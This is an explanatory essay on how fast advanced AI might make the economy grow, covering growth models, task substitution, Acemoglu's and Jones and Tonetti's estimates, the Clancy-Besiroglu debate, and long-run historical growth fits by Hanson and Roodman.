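# How fast could advanced AI make the economy and technology grow?

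## How growth is measured and what growth models say

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, a period that includes electrification, the car, the computer and the internet. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether, and by how much, AI will change that rate. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2025) describes a wide range of forecasts in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. The investment manager ARK Invest considers growth of 7% a year plausible, and the research organisation Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met.

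Acemoglu's number is a forecast, while Epoch AI's depends on conditions that may never be met. A third kind of claim concerns how fast mines, power stations and factories could physically expand if someone tried to expand them. A person can expect growth to stay low and still accept a high figure for growth if machines did all the work people now do, and a very high one for what is physically possible.

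### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods avoids double counting, so the steel in a car counts once, as part of the car. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Real growth is growth adjusted for inflation, so if the value of output rises by 5% while prices rise by 3%, real growth is about 1.9%. Growth rates here are real unless otherwise noted. GDP measures what people pay for, so a technical advance hardly affects it until someone turns it into something they can sell.

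Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in the size of an economy over time, and doubling times make this easier to see. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
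| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

For low growth rates, dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time in years (the "rule of 70"). At 2%, this correctly gives 35 years. At 100%, it gives 0.7 years, although an economy growing at that annual rate takes a full year to double. The rule fails there because it applies to continuous rates, in which growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. Models written as differential equations use continuous rates, so a reader who takes them for annual rates will understate the growth they describe. With a continuous rate r, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ r. A rate of 0.79 a year therefore means doubling in 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months. Over a full year, output rises by a factor of 2.2, which is annual growth of 120%, not 79%.

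### The modern record

Economists call the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest GDP per person the frontier, and usually take the United States to represent it. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a long review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates that GDP per person at the frontier has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration and perhaps some slowing recently. On a logarithmic chart, the American series is close to a straight line apart from the Great Depression, while the English and Western European series are less regular. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, finds the same 2% rate going back 150 years. Growth at that rate from 1880 to 2023 multiplies income about seventeen times.

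World output grows somewhat faster than output per person at the frontier, because the population is rising and poorer countries are catching up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.3% for 2024 in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) gives newer IMF figures of 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026. In round numbers, the world economy has recently grown roughly 3% a year.

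Individual countries have done much better. Harford notes that China, Japan and South Korea all grew at around 7% a year for long stretches. At that rate an economy doubles every decade, and children born when their parents were thirty would be about eight times as rich as their parents were at the same age. In their fastest decades, these countries grew at closer to 10% a year. China's official statistics show average growth close to that rate for some thirty years after the 1978 reforms.

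All three were catching up. A country well behind the frontier can buy existing machines, copy methods that work elsewhere and move farmers into factories already designed elsewhere. It still has to save, build and train on a huge scale, but it doesn't have to wait for new inventions. Jones similarly points out that nobody thinks Singapore or Luxembourg grows only through its own researchers' ideas, since nearly every country eventually benefits from ideas created anywhere. Catching up adds less to growth as the gap to the frontier closes. The IMF now forecasts growth of 4.5% for China in 2026 and 4.0% in 2027, though weak domestic demand and high oil prices explain part of the slowdown.

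Catch-up growth shows that a large society can build factories, housing and power stations fast enough to sustain growth of 7 to 10% a year for decades. But it gives no example of the world's most advanced economy growing that fast, because that economy has no more advanced economy to copy.

### The production function

A growth model has two parts: a rule for turning inputs into output, and rules for how the inputs change over time. The first is the production function. A common version, with the labour share that the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use in one of their models, is

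Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. Economists read A loosely as the level of technology, though it also reflects things like better management. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both the workers and the machines doubles output. According to the replication argument, building a second identical factory and staffing it with identical workers should double production.

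Doubling the machines alone does far less. If output starts at 100 and capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises to 123. Doubling capital again brings it to 152. The second doubling takes twice as many new machines as the first but adds only 29 to output, compared with 23. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, and at some point every worker is busy running the machines that are already there. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

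The usual rule for capital is that it grows by investment and shrinks by wear:

change in K per year = s × Y − δ × K

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. Take output of 100, capital of 300, an investment share of 25% and wear of 5%. Investment is 25, wear is 15, and capital grows by 10. But wear rises in step with capital while output lags behind, so the gain gets smaller every year. With labour and technology fixed, growth stops when capital reaches about 620 and output about 124. Thrift has made this economy a quarter richer, once.

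In this framework, growth in A keeps output per person rising. If A grows by 1.4% a year, growth in output per person settles at 2%, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital. Most of the studies Davidson examined that project world output to 2100 assume a constant growth rate for technology. Such models are called exogenous because their source of growth comes from outside the model. They can extend the 2% trend but can't explain why it was 2%, so they offer little guidance on what would change it.

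### The elasticity of substitution

The function above treats labour as a single input, but automation happens task by task, so economists need to know how well one task can substitute for another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A very high value means that users switch freely to whichever input is cheaper, while zero means that they use the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

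Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine tasks with a standard formula. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂ it is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this reduces to 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks are at 10, total output is 5. Raising the first task tenfold, to 100, increases the total to 9.1. Raising it to a million brings the total very close to 10, which it can never exceed while the second task stays at 10. When σ is 2, the same tenfold improvement increases the total from 40 to 173, and further improvement increases it without limit.

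When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and the slowest task limits total output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, though its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

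Substitution between tasks is different from substitution between people and machines within a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and a firm uses whichever costs less per unit. Suppose an hour of machine time costs $10 and yields 50 parts, while an hour of labour costs $30 and yields 100. The machine makes a part for 20 cents and the worker for 30, so the firm automates. But the finished product may still need an inspection that only a person can do, however cheap the parts become. Total output can therefore be limited by one task even after machines have completely replaced people in another.

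### The idea production function

One explanation for A is that it comes from people finding new ideas. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same one. A thousand workers need a thousand computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be invented only once for all of them to use it. This leads to increasing returns. Doubling factories and workers doubles output, and if technology also improves by 25%, output rises to 2.5 times its original level.

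Jones describes the search for ideas with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, since two teams may pursue the same discovery. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever.

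Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, with λ set at one. Suppose a group of researchers now improves technology by 1% a year. Once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers would improve it by only an eighth of 1% a year, because two to the third power is eight. Keeping the rate at 1% would take eight times as many researchers, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

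Each advance in computer chips has added much less to the difficulty of the next. Transistor density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end of that period a doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. Jones estimates that β is about 0.2 for chips, which means that each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15%. Because β differs so much, an estimate for one technology may not apply to another, and an estimate for a single industry may not apply to the whole economy.

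Researchers often express the same facts as returns to research, the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ is one, this equals 1 ÷ β. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32 for American total factor productivity, so doubling cumulative research effort would raise productivity by about a quarter.

In Jones's semi-endogenous model, growth comes from research, but research can't grow faster than the population indefinitely, and population growth is set outside the model. In the long run, the growth rate of income per person is therefore proportional to the growth rate of the population. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a population that grows by 1% a year keeps technology growing by only a third of 1%. Other sources can raise growth above this rate for a time. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth,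 and the rest to more schooling, better use of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research. None of these can increase forever, so even 2% growth is not guaranteed to last in this model.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same time. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as an equation in which output Y increases each year by an amount proportional to Y^c, with c greater than one. If c equals one, growth is exponential. The table compares two imaginary economies that both start at a continuous growth rate of 2.5% a year, one growing exponentially and the other hyperbolically with c = 2.

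| Output | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 55 | 30 | 10% |
| 8 | 83 | 35 | 20% |
| 16 | 111 | 37.5 | 40% |

These economies would be hard to tell apart for about the first decade. The formula for the second gives infinite output by year 40, which no real economy can produce, so it must stop holding before then. It can describe a period of accelerating growth before some limit takes effect.

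Hyperbolic growth becomes possible when extra output increases all the inputs that produce further output. In a modern economy, output pays for more machines and research, but richer people don't have more children, so extra output doesn't increase the supply of labour. World growth sped up over the long run before 1900, and models with this feedback can produce acceleration again if AI replaces labour.

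### Explosive growth and fast takeoff

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. This threshold is a convention, not a physical or economic boundary. The definition depends only on how fast GWP grows, not on whether the growth rate is rising. Exponential growth at a steady 35% a year is therefore explosive, but growth that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% a year over several centuries is too slow to qualify, even though it may be hyperbolic.

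Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition to exclude recoveries from disaster, requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and it rebounded to 95 the next year, output would have grown 36%, but the year would not count because output would still be below its old peak.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories don't specify exactly when a takeoff starts and ends. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output instead, which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts. Takeoff is slow if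 world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

A doubling over four years means average growth of about 19% a year. If world output grows by 20% a year for four years and then by 100% in the fifth, it has already doubled before the jump, so the takeoff is slow. If growth in the first four years is instead 3%, 3%, 5% and 15%, output rises by only 28% before the same jump, and the takeoff is fast.

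A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still be very quick. A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about one eightieth of human output to matching it, and world output slightly more than doubled, counting growth in human output. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow because the four-year doubling finished before the one-year doubling began. Leaving out growth in human output, world output grew by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% a year over the five years.

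## The view that growth will stay close to its historical rate

People who expect growth at the frontier to stay near 2% a year point out that electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers didn't raise it. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI would be different. They considered AI that could do most or all of the tasks people now do, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, sustained for at least a decade. Even with such AI, Clancy gave explosive growth a probability of only 10 to 20%, while Besiroglu gave it 65%.

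Clancy pointed out that it is hard to tell from a chart of American economic growth when electricity, modern chemistry or the computer arrived. One explanation is that such inventions stopped growth from falling. Because ideas get harder to find, an economy may need a regular supply of great inventions just to keep growing at 2%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* describes one possible outcome in which AI is the latest of these inventions and keeps growth at its old rate for a while longer.

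Another reading is that technology advances by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If productivity rises by two points a year, growth is 2% when the level is 100 and 1% when it is 200. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one break in the American productivity series in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. A major invention can increase the yearly gain, but the percentage rate then starts to fall again. The essay predicts that AI will bring a possibly dramatic but temporary speed-up, and calls sustained growth of 30% a year hard to imagine.

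Clancy explains the steady rate with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Inventing new technology involves a huge number of tasks, all of them necessary. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the others, so each remaining task gets about 1% more workers. But because ideas are getting harder to find, each task also needs 1% more hours each year. The two effects cancel out, so a century of continuous automation produces steady growth. Growth can explode in this model only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

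Besiroglu thinks AI could raise growth above its historical rate. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them at considerable expense. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and investors can buy more computing power far faster than a society can raise and train more engineers. Clancy replied that developers had already increased the computing power used to train AI systems about 100-million-fold in a decade without any effect on economic growth. But firms had barely begun to use AI for paid work by then, so this is weak evidence about more capable systems.

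### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.1 percentage points a year comes from a short calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). When a small group of tasks becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the percentage fall in their cost. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut their cost by 14.4%:

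0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu based the cost saving on two studies of early AI tools, in professional writing and customer support, which suggested that AI reduces labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost of those tasks falls by 14.4%. He then cut the ten-year gain to 0.53%, because the studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones.

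The first and third inputs are out of date because AI has improved since 2024. The 19.9% relied on judgements about what language models of GPT-4's generation could help with, and the studies behind the cost saving measured chatbots assisting a person. Newer systems complete much longer pieces of work alone. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These results don't directly give a new cost saving, because someone still needs to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, so it was always a rough guide to language models.

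Doubling all three inputs would multiply the gain by eight, to 5.3% over ten years, which is still only about half a percentage point a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. Under either estimate, frontier growth would stay at around 3% or less, even with the extra investment that higher productivity would bring. But the method works only for small changes, and Acemoglu deliberately left out the possibility that AI transforms scientific research. His estimate is therefore of little use for predicting growth in an economy where AI does most of the work.

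### What happens when some tasks become free

The weak-links argument applies to that more extreme case. With two essential tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in one task's output less than doubles the total. That task also becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, which makes further improvements in it matter much less.

When productivity grows quickly in an industry, its products become cheaper and a larger share of spending goes to industries that improve slowly. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. As a result, growth depends more and more on the tasks that are hard to improve. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of televisions, which have become much cheaper while health care and child care have become more expensive.

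In Jones and Tonetti's framework, the size of the limit can be worked out for tasks that become completely free, meaning that machines supply as much of them as anyone wants at no cost. Suppose people initially do all the work, and the free tasks originally accounted for a share s of total cost. If the displaced workers do nothing else, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If they move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 2 if they move and 1 if they don't.

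| Initial cost share of the free tasks | Displaced workers | Output multiplied by | Extra growth if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Do nothing else | 2 | 3.5% a year |
| 50% | Move to remaining tasks | 4 | 7.2% a year |
| 90% | Do nothing else | 10 | 12% a year |
| 90% | Move to remaining tasks | 100 | 26% a year |

In the last row, the economy starts with ten equal tasks, and nine become free. Removing these nine limits raises output tenfold. The remaining task then gets ten times as many workers, and output rises tenfold again.

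Weak links therefore limit the level of output, but growth toward that limit can still be very fast. A hundredfold gain over 20 years, added to 2% underlying growth, would bring annual growth close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Besiroglu similarly argued that AI could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100 even if a quarter of all tasks were never automated. With 75% of tasks free and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a 16-fold gain, at the low end of his range.

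The better-known examples also depend heavily on whether displaced workers move to other work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise American GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than a fifth at 0.3. Both calculations assume that nothing else changes, so the accountants and programmers AI replaces don't add to output anywhere else.

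### How much past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti used the same framework to explain growth in the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics gave them output, productivity and the shares of income going to capital and labour, but nobody had recorded the share of tasks done by machines. So they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far businesses had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, businesses automated an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

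The moment of automation adds nothing to productivity in their model. A firm replaces a person with a machine when the two cost the same, so the task is no cheaper on the day of the switch. The benefit comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have. Productivity growth is therefore equal to a baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks, plus capital's share of income multiplied by the difference between the growth rates of machine and human productivity. For the private business sector, this gives

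1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

To calculate the first term on the right, Jones and Tonetti start with output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3% a year. As machines took over tasks, people concentrated on fewer of them. With an elasticity of 0.3, this accounts for 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4% a year, which leaves slightly less than zero for people getting better at individual tasks and for every other source of growth. Machines must then account for the rest, so their productivity within tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector they studied and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

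They also estimated that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Better machines would have made the automated tasks so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the tasks still done by people would have limited the sector's growth. This supports Clancy's reading of history, since it shows that automation can be responsible for most growth without making growth accelerate.

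The exact figures are uncertain. The January 2026 draft, which used an elasticity of 0.5, gave a loss of 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen without new automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The results also depend heavily on the answers from Deep Research. If the true pace of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human productivity growth shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in the January draft that the ChatGPT estimates were the weak link in their results.

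### The projected path

Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. In one of the two futures they simulate, machines throughout the economy improve at their historical rate. The newest figures for this future are in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May 2026, where growth rises from 2.0% a year through 2.3% and 2.6% to 3.0% over several decades. In the March draft of the paper, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

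In the other future, which the slides call "Moore's Law Everywhere", every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.7%, more than double the actual rate, and reaches 13% by 2040. The March draft uses the same elasticity in both of its simulations, yet growth in 2040 is close to 10% in the fast case and only slightly above 2% in the slow one. So over the next few decades, the speed of automation has a much larger effect than any other difference between the two futures.

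Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. At historical rates of improvement, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one can tell from current growth figures which one the economy is on.

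The main reply to the weak-links argument is that human labour limits growth only while some essential task still needs people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Jones, accepts the model but expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, with energy and other physical inputs as the remaining weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs the economy needs in order to grow.

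The two sides disagree mostly about robots and hardly at all about economics. The blog post's main evidence is rapid improvement on METR's tasks and other cognitive benchmarks, which its author claims will carry over to physical work. Some robotics research supports this claim, but tests of computer work can't show when a robot will be able to rewire an old house reliably and cheaply. If robots become able to do such work, the model's own equations allow explosive growth, and the models with no human tasks left describe what follows.

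### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily businesses substitute capital for labour. They cite a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues that supports an average of about 0.3, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. These figures should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because a business can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks as well as by changing how much of each task it uses. This is why Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 in March. Their January draft used 0.5, and Bayesian Investor gives 0.2 for the version discussed in July.

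Computers provide more direct evidence. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted towards it as it became cheaper, and computers' share of income would have kept growing. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, which fits an elasticity below one. This evidence is less informative about AI that can do many different jobs, because most of those computers could do only a limited range of tasks.

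The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. If machines do 95% of tasks for free and people keep doing the other 5%, with no workers moving between them, output rises about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, 20-fold at 0.5 and 8,000-fold at 0.75. In the earlier example, where 90% of tasks are free and workers move to the rest, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the gain from 100-fold to 27-fold. A 27-fold gain over 20 years is still about 18% growth a year.

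The effect on near-term projections is much smaller, because Jones and Tonetti refit the model to past growth each time they change the elasticity. The January draft, with an elasticity of 0.5, projected that accelerating growth would make people 19% richer in 2060, compared with 13% in the March draft. In the long run, if machines keep improving at historical rates and the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never vanishes, growth eventually explodes in the January version. In the more cautious March version, it levels off at 19% a year, which is still far above today's rate, but only in the distant future.

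All of these calculations also assume a single, constant elasticity. Existing studies cover ordinary changes in prices and wages, but the projections apply their results to tasks that become thousands of times cheaper. Clancy argues more broadly that the further economists take a model from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. This objection applies equally to precise forecasts of fast and slow growth.

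### Regulation, adoption and demand for people

A machine that can do a job may still take decades to spread through an economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a successful government-sponsored race in 2005. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, so a machine that does it well can make the rest of their work more valuable.

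The longer this delay, the less the same eventual gain adds to annual growth. The hundredfold gain in the earlier example adds 26% a year if it is spread over 20 years, but less than 10% if it is spread over 50. The fourfold gain adds 7.2% a year over 20 years and 2.8% over 50. Slow adoption can therefore keep growth well below the explosive range even if the eventual gain is enormous.

Clancy expects many small obstacles to add up. American regulators require clinical trials for new drugs and clearance for autonomous aircraft, builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, and doctors, lawyers, engineers and plumbers need licences. Crops take time to grow, and researchers have to wait to see how a disease progresses. Much of what workers know is unwritten, so a machine may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice. Clancy doesn't think any one of these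 obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but each would hold back a different part of the economy.

Besiroglu thinks money and better research methods could remove many of these obstacles. If AI could multiply output many times over, governments and businesses would have a very strong reason to change or avoid the rules. A company could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and better simulations could replace some experiments. But he accepts that regulation has probably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, and that it could do the same to AI. Clancy considers most of these replies speculative. He notes that the argument about regulation works only if AI is already powerful enough to make the rules very costly, and it may not get that far if the other obstacles hold it back first.

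Demand for human services is a different kind of obstacle, because better machines may not remove it. People still pay for live concerts even though they can listen to the best performances ever recorded, and many prefer to be taught in person. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour before tips, several times the average wage in India. Other workers' productivity has made customers rich enough to pay a person to serve them. If people spend most of their additional income on such services, human time could still limit growth even when factories no longer need workers.

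That would limit GDP more than it would limit physical production. Suppose factories increase their output by 50% a year, but people spend only 5% of their income on factory products. This adds 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth, and spending on human services determines most of the rest. The result would be different if the factory owners spent their profits on more factories, since machine-made goods would then remain a large part of total spending. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay argues that this couldn't last, because production would exceed what consumers want to buy and profits would collapse.

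## The view that long-run history points to another acceleration

Growth of 2% a year is recent, as Benjamin Jones, who helped build the automation model that Clancy uses, points out in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* Average income in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to stay alive. If it had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been at starvation level only about 230 years ago. Growth in income per person must therefore have been close to zero for almost all of human history, and then at some point risen a great deal.

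Some researchers conclude that economic growth could speed up again. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another increase, since nobody fully understands why growth rose in the past or why it then stayed constant. Others fit a curve to thousands of years of economic history and extend it into the future. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes history as a few long eras with a jump in the growth rate from each to the next, while Michael Kremer and David Roodman describe a single process that has been speeding up throughout.

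### World output since 10,000 BCE

In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman starts with about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, each producing $400 worth of goods a year in 1990 prices, an estimate of bare subsistence. World output was then $1.6 billion a year. He puts it at $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, so growth averaged about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 2.3% a year after. Over the whole period, the population grew about 1,900-fold and output per person about 24-fold.

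The online essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong.

| Year the doubling ended | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The early figures are very uncertain. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, as saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong estimated early income per person from the rate of population growth, so his output figures for ancient times are largely derived from the population figures, and fitting a curve to both does not provide two independent tests.

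Estimates for the time before farming are even weaker. DeLong took his from a single source that was already about forty years old. Hanson replaced them with two figures from more recent research, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes Hanson's objection but finds DeLong's figures plausible, and its own conclusions don't depend on them.

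### Growth as a sequence of eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from the observation that, at any time, some activities are growing faster than the economy as a whole. Nearly all of them slow down as they become large. Very rarely, one keeps its pace until it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at that activity's rate. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every 15 years, while everything else barely grows. For decades it hardly affects total output, but after about a century it is as large as the rest of the economy.

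Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output, in a paper he revised in 2000. His preferred version has three eras.

| Era | Doubling time | Increase in speed over the previous era | Doublings of output during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | More than 9.2 so far |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years only once the industrial era is fully under way, and it puts the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2020. The change from foraging to farming was much sharper than this one. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and workers, so one largely replaced the other, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories,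 which supplied farms with better tools. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later IEEE Spectrum article for a general audience, he says the first transition took a few thousand years and the second a few centuries, each less than the time output had previously needed to double.

To predict the next era, Hanson assumes that growth will speed up by about as much as it did before. He
divides a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the size of each earlier jump. Farming's jump of 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and industry's jump of 144 gives 2.3 weeks. He adds a third case from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, and foraging economies grew about 150 times faster than that. Another jump of this size would give a doubling time of just over two weeks.

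He estimates the date similarly, assuming that output doubles about as many times in each era. If the industrial era had lasted as many doublings as foraging or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, it will end in 2072. Another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

The forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks therefore rests on two economic transitions, one comparison with evolution, and the way the model joins the eras together. When Hanson added exponential curves instead, he needed four of them, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. The increases in speed then ranged from about 4-fold to 270-fold, and the next doubling time from about 20 days to four years, which is too slow to count as explosive growth. This version fitted the data almost as well, with an average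 error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, so the historical data are hardly enough to distinguish a doubling time of four years from one of two weeks.

Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum shows the same sensitivity. He uses the observed doubling time of 15 years and past jumps of 60-fold and 250-fold, yet predicts that output will double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. His shorter range fits the 6.3-year figure better. Econlib's *nonlinear think* (2004) quotes another version of the forecast, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days beginning within about seventy years.

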